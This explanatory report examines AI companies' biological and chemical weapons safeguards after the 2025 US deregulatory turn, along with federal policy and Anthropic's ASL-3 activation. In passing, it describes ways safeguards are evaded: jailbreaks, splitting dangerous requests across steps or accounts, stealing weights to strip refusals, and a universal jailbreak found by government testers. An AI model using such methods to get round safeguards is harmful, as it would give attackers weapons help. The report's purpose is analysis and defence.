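# Biological and chemical weapons safeguards at AI companies after the 2025 US deregulatory turn

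## The safeguards and the competing explanations for them

Biological and chemical weapons safeguards are the measures an AI company takes to stop people from using its models to make such weapons. Companies usually group them under CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological and chemical weapons get most of the attention because an attacker needs fewer materials to make them than to make radiological or nuclear ones, a point OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) makes in setting its risk levels.

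In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and in July it published an AI Action Plan built on deregulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, concludes that the revocation weakened the federal baseline and reduced outside constraint on the laboratories. Companies nevertheless tightened their safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, switched on protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In June OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it expected its coming models to reach High capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests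 could not rule out such help. There are at least five explanations for why companies tightened their safeguards while federal pressure eased, and much of the public evidence fits several of them.

### What a safeguard consists of

The safeguards aim to prevent uplift, meaning any increase a model gives in a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what they could do without it. That person is usually a novice. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried less about new biological threats than about amateurs reproducing what experts already know how to make.

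The first safeguard is refusal training, which takes place while the developer is still building the model. Staff train the model to imitate examples of declining requests for weapons help, then train it further using human preferences between competing answers as a reward signal. Questions about virology or genetic engineering are harder to handle than plain requests for weapons help, because most people who ask them have legitimate reasons. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company trains its public models to answer such questions with high-level explanations and to leave out step-by-step protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A carefully designed prompt, called a jailbreak,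 can get round the training, and further training on a small set of harmful material can undo it.

Safety classifiers cover some of that gap. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless CBRN conversations and runs them in real time. It particularly aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across most questions in a dangerous field. Attackers can still evade classifiers by splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Heidecke told Axios that even one error in 100,000 would be too many and that detection needed "near perfection". A filter strict enough to meet that standard will also block many legitimate biologists,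 including paying customers.

Account monitoring is slower and looks for patterns across a user's questions. A user could assemble a weapons protocol from fifty questions that each pass the filter. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. The company can suspend the account and, in egregious cases, may notify the police. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls OpenAI's approach commendable but leaves open how well it will withstand jailbreaks in practice.

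A thief could bypass all of these safeguards by copying the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The thief could then run the model with no classifier or monitoring and train the refusals away. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls around its weights. Some are ordinary good practice, such as requiring two people to authorize access. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files takes long enough for someone to notice.

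Trusted access loosens the restrictions for people the company has vetted. In its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records a plan from October 2024 to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. OpenAI has since applied the idea to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company opened the model to government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefense missions. Such programmes let a company keep its scientific customers without relaxing the filter for everybody.

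### How a threshold brings the safeguards into force

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that ties stronger protections to more dangerous model capabilities. The company sets a capability threshold, tests each new model against it, and promises to have certain protections in place before releasing a model that reaches it.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, following a suggestion from the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) modeled its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety standards that US laboratories follow when they handle pathogens. An ASL-2 model might offer bioweapon information that no search engine provides, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared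 with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety work fell behind their capabilities.

OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023, with a scale of low, medium, high and critical. A medium model helps experts create a known threat, while a high one gives meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The company scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and allowed itself to release only those whose second score was medium or lower. The April 2025 revision kept this principle, and OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

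How much uplift a company finds depends on the baseline it uses. If a company compared its model with whatever else was on the market, one dangerous product from a competitor would make every later product look harmless. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's 2025 definition compares a model with the tools available in 2021 (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), which has much the same effect.

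The burden of proof matters at least as much. Anthropic must apply the stricter standard to any model that it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The company activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because evaluators were uncertain whether the model needed those protections.

No outside body enforces these commitments, and Anthropic judges its own compliance. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a May 2025 TIME article, Perrigo identified no external penalty for a breach except possible damage to the company's reputation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the accountability of such commitments as "failing" because the laboratories define safety, grade their own performance and revise the terms unilaterally. By December 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks,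 nine of which set capability thresholds.

### Five explanations

According to the conviction explanation, companies keep these safeguards because their leaders and staff believe the danger is real. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, defended this explanation for Anthropic. He judged that Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, "aren't faking it", and that their quarrel with the White House reflects a real disagreement about the nature of the technology. This is a journalist's judgment of character, and the size of the possible loss provides a better argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. If an engineered pathogen could do the same, even a small chance of having helped its maker justifies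 an expensive precaution, whoever governs in Washington. Anthropic also wrote its thresholds down in 2023, when by its own estimate its models did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, which supports this explanation.

The strategy explanation is that companies keep safeguards to shape, pre-empt or profit from regulation. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave a blunt version of it in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and holding it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture here means, in Gizmodo's paraphrase of his complaint, that Anthropic pushes for policies that would benefit it and stifle newcomers.

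The argument is stronger without the accusation of fear-mongering. If a company has already built its classifiers and hired its biosecurity experts, a law requiring both costs it very little and costs a small competitor a great deal, whether or not anyone in the company is sincere. Companies that act early may also shape the rules that follow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) observes that self-regulation often serves as the foundation for other regulatory approaches, and Anthropic said when it published its policy that it hoped to provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". Safeguards may also bring in revenue directly. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that safety and security were becoming services that would "pencil out for investors".

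Sacks's accusation, though, concerns Anthropic's public warnings and its influence on state laws. A company can warn and lobby without running a costly filter over its customers' conversations, so extending the accusation to the safeguards requires a further, plausible assumption that the warnings would not be credible without them. People on both sides also have interests at stake. Sacks was defending his own administration's policy, and Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in it (Fortune, 2025). Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites as a dissenter, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but argues that the company benefits from their concern all the same. If he is right, the same people can act from both conviction and strategy, and the useful question is which prevails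 when the two conflict.

The substitution explanation is that European and state rules replaced federal pressure. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which AI providers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers defined by model capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. METR prints clauses from both texts beside the matching parts of the companies' policies, and the resemblance is close. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is explicitly meant to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's. Legal compliance plainly shapes the companies' documents now, but it explains less well how the safeguards began, since the first frameworks are almost two years older than the Code and lawmakers may have copied the companies. Anthropic also activated ASL-3 two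 months before the Code appeared, which fits this explanation only if the company was acting in anticipation.

A less political explanation is that companies wrote rules in 2023 and their models later became capable enough to trigger them, so the overlap with the federal turn is a coincidence. Anthropic predicted in version 1.0 that its ASL-3 commitments would become "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter "in the next year or two". It activated the ASL-3 standard twenty months later. Anthropic had tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it did not need the stricter standard, but Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work. METR recounts a similar progression at OpenAI, from models that helped experts with planning to one "on the cusp" of helping novices.

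This is probably the best account of the timing, but it does not explain why the companies kept their rules when they could have changed them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 activation, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working under a state's control. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the company could also have narrowed the requirement much further. One of the other explanations has to account for why it didn't.

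The last explanation is that companies fear lawsuits and ruined reputations. If an attacker killed people with a model's help, the developer could expect both, even in a country with no AI statute. A company with this fear would favour precautions that outsiders can see. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) provides a little evidence of such a preference. It cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary commitments, which found that they did best on content provenance measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Watermarks are easier for outsiders to check than weight security, but they may also be cheaper, and the study did not cover the protections of 2025.

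The predictions below are inferences from each explanation taken alone.

| Explanation | Timing | Which companies act | Costly measures nobody required | When safeguards cost customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Follows the leaders' own view of the danger, whatever the government does | Those whose founders and staff voiced the fear before it paid | Some, including measures outsiders cannot see | The company accepts losses, but may trim false alarms |
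| Strategy | Clusters around bills, hearings and negotiations | Those that would gain most from rules that burden rivals | Few, and well publicised | The company retreats once lost sales exceed the regulatory gain |
| Substitution | Follows legal deadlines in Europe and the states | All that the rules cover, whatever their leaders believe | None beyond the legal text | The company keeps the legal minimum |
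| Rising capability | Follows test results on new models | Those with the strongest models and a rule already in print | Only what the framework lists | The safeguard stays until the company rewrites the rule |
| Liability or reputation | Follows incidents, lawsuits and press attention | Those with famous brands and money to lose in court | Visible ones | The company weighs lost sales against expected damages and embarrassment |

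The timing of the safeguards does little to distinguish the explanations, because stronger models, the European code, state bills and a public feud all came within a few months of one another in 2025. Behaviour under commercial pressure would be better evidence, but Anthropic had arranged to face little of it. In 2023 Anthropic promised that its policy would not disrupt the availability of its products. Two years later Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers", and explained that the new classifiers targeted pandemic-scale weapons and let some lesser ones through. A company would want such narrow filters whether its motives were sincere or calculating.

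### How much an observation can show

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty exact. To compare two explanations, take the odds between them before the observation and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability under conviction ÷ probability under strategy)

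Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that someone considers conviction and strategy equally likely motives, and a company then announces stricter biological safeguards for a new model. If a company that fears catastrophe would do this with probability 0.9, and one that wants to influence regulation would do it with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The probability of conviction then rises from 50 percent to about 56 percent. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence about motive, though it may be important for safety.

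Five such announcements from one company provide little more evidence than the first alone, because the same policy produced them all. Once the first is known, the others are nearly certain under both explanations, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Five independent observations of this strength would multiply the odds by about 3.5 and raise the probability of the conviction explanation to 78 percent.

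Suppose a large customer threatens to leave over a safeguard that no law requires and no outsider can see. Under conviction, the company might keep the safeguard with probability 0.6, because even sincere managers compromise. Under strategy, the probability might be 0.1, because there is no regulator or audience to impress. If the company keeps it, the ratio of these probabilities is 6, and the probability of conviction rises from 50 to 86 percent. Keeping the safeguard is less probable under conviction than the announcement was (0.6 against 0.9), but it is much stronger evidence for conviction because it is so unlikely under strategy.

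If the company drops the safeguard instead, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, and the probability of conviction falls to about 31 percent. This changes the odds less than keeping the safeguard would have, because a company that believes in the danger may also drop a filter that mostly blocks vaccine researchers. The reason for the change therefore matters as much as the change itself. Both explanations predict that a company would loosen a filter after measuring its false alarms while keeping the block on weapons work.

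The same arithmetic applies to any other pair of explanations. Rising capability and conviction both make a stricter safeguard likely just after a worrying test result, so seeing one barely helps distinguish between them. It is stronger evidence against substitution if no legal deadline was near. The most informative events tend to happen in private, in contract negotiations and security budgets, so outsiders mostly have to work from what companies publish or file: amendments to their frameworks, restrictions tightened or relaxed after release, and requests to governments.

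## The 2025 federal turn and what it left in place

How surprising it is that companies kept their safeguards depends on how much federal pressure they were under before 2025. That pressure came from promises the White House collected in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, rules on buying synthetic DNA, and testing agreements with a new government institute. No federal rule required a company to put a safeguard on a model. Only the executive order placed legal duties on AI developers, and these were limited to reporting.

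### Federal pressure before January 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights and test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The tests were to cover biosecurity. Eight more companies made commitments in September. Companies faced little penalty for breaking these promises beyond damage to their reputations.

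Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models". These included general-purpose models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical and biological weapons, which is close to what the companies call uplift. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards because, as Paul Scharre of the security think tank CNAS (2023) noted, refusal training is cheap to undo.

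The White House used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Under it, the Commerce Department had to require developers to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

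The duty covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no biological results to report. The order also did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done alarmingly well on such tests.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also made owners report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under 17 minutes.

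The lower figure made sense because biological models are small and much of their danger comes from the data. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* identifies Evo 2 as the largest biological model in mid-2025, trained with 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 22 times the biological threshold and one forty-fourth of the general one. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the reporting duty ended. It is uncertain whether the duty would have covered it, because its main developer, the Arc Institute, is a nonprofit and the order referred to "companies".

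Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The order also required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess which models posed CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. Those recommendations could have led to requirements beyond reporting, and a company reading the order in 2023 had reason to expect them.

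The order also dealt with synthetic DNA. A person with a dangerous design still needs the physical genetic material, and many laboratories buy theirs from companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A careful supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Federal guidance on this had existed since 2010 as a voluntary best practice, and Biden's order made it a condition of funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The White House science office, OSTP, published the details on April 29, 2024, in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Anyone taking federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. The requirement applied directly to laboratories and indirectly to their suppliers,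 but not to AI developers.

The US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the government's own testing. Although no law required it, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including on biology.

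| Measure | What it meant for an AI developer | Legal duty on the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Test for biological and other risks before release; protect weights | No |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting section | Above the compute thresholds, report training plans, weight security and test results | Yes, under the Defense Production Act |
| DNA synthesis screening framework, 2024 | Nothing directly | No; the duty fell on federally funded laboratories |
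| AI Safety Institute agreements, 2024 | Give government testers early access to models | No law required an agreement |

### From the revocation to the Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 as part of a broader order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". This ended the reporting duties under Executive Order 14110. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for the United States to keep its dominance in AI and commissioned an action plan, but contained no substitute for the reports.

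The voluntary commitments and the testing agreements did not depend on the revoked order, and the screening framework remained in place for a while after the revocation. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, suppliers to federally funded researchers had to take six actions from April 26, 2025. Trump had revoked the order behind these requirements three months earlier.

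Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris on February 11 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising technology. David Sacks made much the same complaint about Anthropic eight months later.

On May 5 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It mainly addressed dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It also required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The suppliers' duties under the framework had taken effect nine days earlier. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, added a notice to the top of its page on the rules, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and promised an update once a new framework was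 available.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the same announcement made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would work through voluntary agreements and help industry write voluntary standards.

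### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Most of it is about removing rules, building data centers and exporting American technology. It also proposes withholding some federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws. The last two passages are the ones that matter for biological and chemical weapons.

The first is about evaluating frontier models. The White House accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and it lists cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The companies worry mostly about novices with a grievance, but the White House argues in the Plan that, because American models lead, the dangers found in them indicate what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing for that purpose is useful to the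 government even if nobody restricts a model afterwards.

Under the Plan, CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have weapons expertise. It is also to examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior. Agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers, and research institutions are to help CAISI and the national security agencies build evaluations and keep them current. The developers' role is to cooperate. The passage does not specify whether testing should come before release or what result would be too dangerous, and it gives CAISI no power to act on such a result. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the Plan as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector, which is accurate for this passage.

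The biosecurity passage is much firmer. It recommends that the government "require" every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening and customer checks. It also calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's order had accepted a supplier's attestation as one way to comply, so on this point the Trump administration asked for more than its predecessor. Hopkins, whose center had lobbied for the provision, welcomed it and traced it through the May order back to Executive Order 14110.

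OSTP is also to bring suppliers together to share data on suspicious customers. This addresses split orders, in which a buyer orders fragments of a dangerous sequence from different companies, so that each supplier sees only a harmless piece, and then joins them. Hopkins wrote that the 2024 framework had not fully dealt with this problem, and proposed that a third party hold the order data so that suppliers could not see their competitors' orders. She expected Congress would have to fund this arrangement. The last recommendation in the passage repeats, word for word, the sentence about CAISI's evaluations from the previous page.

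So the administration would not rely on DNA suppliers' own assurances that they screen orders, but it left the testing of AI models voluntary. One practical reason is that research grants give the government leverage over laboratories that it does not have over AI companies. The Defense Production Act did give it some authority over those companies, but it had stopped using the Act for this purpose six months earlier. The Plan also encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them, and that passage does not mention misuse.

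### What the agencies carried out

CAISI continued to test AI companies' systems. In September 2025 Anthropic described how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had attacked, before deployment, the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against weapons questions. The testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic rebuilt part of the system because a patch would not have been enough. In its own account that month, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It credited the British institute with testing the safeguards against biological misuse, which was the most detailed published government work on biological safeguards at OpenAI.

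Most public information about this testing comes from the companies, which choose what to describe and can easily disclose a jailbreak they have already fixed. Still, the Anthropic case is better evidence of federal involvement than anything in the Plan, because government testers changed how a safeguard worked. Hopkins advised CAISI to put pandemic-level risks first, since dozens of biological tests covering every sort of harm would cost too much and draw attention to lesser dangers.

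The partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, went further. It started under Biden, in April 2024, when the agency began assessing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A private company cannot do this well alone because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Its staff may not know which answers are dangerous, and they could not legally collect such answers to find out. The NNSA supplied indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or arms control. Anthropic then trained a classifier on these indicators and tested it with invented conversations.

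In August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, Anthropic reported that the classifier had reached 96 percent accuracy in preliminary testing and that it had begun running it on real traffic. Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how such a filter performs in use, because dangerous conversations are rare. For example, if one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would flag about a thousand harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged some users who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and it used a second review of the wider conversation to identify these false alarms.

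Nobody required this safeguard, and the agency kept working on it through a change of president, which counts against the idea that federal interest in weapons risks collapsed in January 2025. The classifier is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company might want it out of fear of nuclear terrorism or to build good relations with the national security agencies. Anthropic also announced the classifier publicly and offered to share the method with other developers.

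DNA screening went worse for most of the period. The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP, noting that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asking whether a replacement existed. By then observers disagreed about whether the old rules still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats the May 2025 order as having cancelled them. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, took them to be running on schedule. He warned suppliers that from October 13 they would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, not only those that resemble an entry on a list, and noted that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised for this.

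The administration did change other biological policy, publishing its rules on dangerous gain-of-function research on July 28, 2026. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the rules prohibit seven categories of experiment. They still allow purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, and OSTP is to convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI meet. The rules bind scientists, their institutions and federal agencies.

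The replacement for the screening framework came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it largely favorably. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence, with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, apart from limited offline use under NIST's conditions.

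An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also counts toward federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The Action Plan had recommended this enforcement in place of attestation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

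*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays *Science*'s interviews with biosecurity experts, who saw several weaknesses in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who thought the policy worth having, said that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new synthesizers but not the many already in laboratories, for which it only encourages a buyback. She added that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

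The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded customers. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI observes that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Congress could close the gap with a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, which would require screening by all suppliers selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter supporting such legislation. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed any. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How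 the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

### How much pressure on biological risk was lost

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, 122 days after the revocation and 62 days before the Action Plan. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on July 17, six days before the Plan. These dates only partly fit the usual account, in which Washington deregulated and the companies kept their safeguards anyway. Because both decisions came before the Plan, they can't show how a company behaves once a deregulatory plan is in force. Evidence of that has to come from what the companies did from August 2025 onwards.

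The earlier decisions are still relevant. The reporting duties were already gone, Trump had ordered the Plan in January, and after Paris its direction was clear to AI companies. Managers who regarded strict safeguards as a favor to regulators had four months to drop the idea before May 22. But they did not know what the administration would write about biology, and the Plan, when it appeared, included a biosecurity section.

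The administration cut work on CBRN risk less than any other part of the safety agenda. The Plan kept weapons testing but instructed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidance. CAISI's mandate still included biological and chemical weapons, although its name no longer included "safety". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum behind DNA screening to a "rare convergence" of bipartisan security concerns and industry support, along with a series of biosecurity incidents. A company that wanted to please the White House would therefore have had much less reason to weaken its bioweapons filter than its rules on political speech.

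The administration had biosecurity policies on paper, but ChinaTalk judges that after it dropped the Biden framework, biosecurity "largely fell off their radar" until the AI incidents of 2026. The fifteen-month delay supports that judgment. More important here, neither the screening policy nor the research rules apply to AI developers as such. They show that the government cared about pathogens, but they put no pressure on a company deciding how strict to make its classifiers.

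Voluntary testing is weaker than a legal duty, even when both concern the same risk. Under Biden's order, a large developer that withheld its red-team results would have been breaking the law. CAISI sees only what a company agrees to show it, and the company can stop sharing. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, makes the same objection to the voluntary White House accord that AI executives signed with Trump in the autumn of 2026. The accord leaves companies largely free to define their own safeguards and to decide when a risk is serious. Panjabi, who worked in Biden's White House, wants independent evaluators to test models before release and governments to agree in advance how to respond to each warning sign. The executive order of June 2026 widened federal oversight of frontier models but did not introduce licensing.

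Weight security probably lost the most federal oversight. The 2023 order required developers to describe how they physically and digitally protected their weights, which outsiders can't observe by questioning a model. The Plan's passage on evaluation doesn't require this. After January 2025, a company could have let its internal security slip with less risk that a federal official would notice, while CAISI and thousands of hobbyists were still trying to break its public-facing filters.

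The revocation also removed the threat of stricter federal regulation. The White House complained that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection to rules that might follow. Companies that tightened their safeguards in 2023 and 2024 may have been preparing for those rules. By May 2025 they could no longer expect them from the federal government, although they could still expect rules from the EU and California.

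Because federal interest in bioweapons survived in a weaker, voluntary form, a company acting only from strategy still had reason to keep its filters in 2025. Such a company was nearly as likely to keep them as one acting from conviction, so the decision reveals little about motive. If federal interest had vanished, a strategic company would have had much less reason to keep its filters, and keeping them would have been good evidence of conviction. Measures that CAISI does not test and that no company advertises would be more informative, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard includes a few.

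## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. It applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time because it could not show that the model was safe without them. Inferring Anthropic's motives from this decision requires knowing how much choice the company had under its own policy and how burdensome the protections were.

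### The rule and the burden of proof

Anthropic calls this threshold CBRN-3. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier, defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which is a lower bar because a model could reach it by helping with only one stage. In both versions, the baseline is what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure where to set the threshold, and it kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would prompt stronger protections.

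Anthropic fully tests a model when it is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. The testers use a version without refusal training, since a thief or a skilled jailbreaker would get past the refusals. They must make the case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with improvements that outsiders could make after release. If the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy find the case good enough, the model keeps the baseline ASL-2 protections, which include refusal training and defenses against opportunistic theft. Otherwise, ASL-3 applies. The company also promised to notify the US government of any model that needed more than ASL-2, and this promise stayed in the policy after the reporting duty in Biden's order had ended.

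Anthropic committed to ASL-3 in 2023 and adopted this burden of proof in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy, both before the federal turn to deregulation. Under version 1.0, Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with the positive case because, Anthropic argued, fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too conservative. The change gave Anthropic more freedom to choose its tests, but it also meant that an ambiguous result would count against the model.

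Claude 3.7 Sonnet had met this burden, although its testers saw some improvement on weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected future models to come near the threshold soon, so it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them in place before the policy required them and to get practice in running them.

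Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next top model before it finished testing Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic presented launching under ASL-3 as a precaution that its policy permits, and reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. But once the company conceded that it could not rule out the model having reached the threshold, its policy required the protections.

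### The tests of Opus 4

In the most informative test, described in the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic measured whether Claude helps people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

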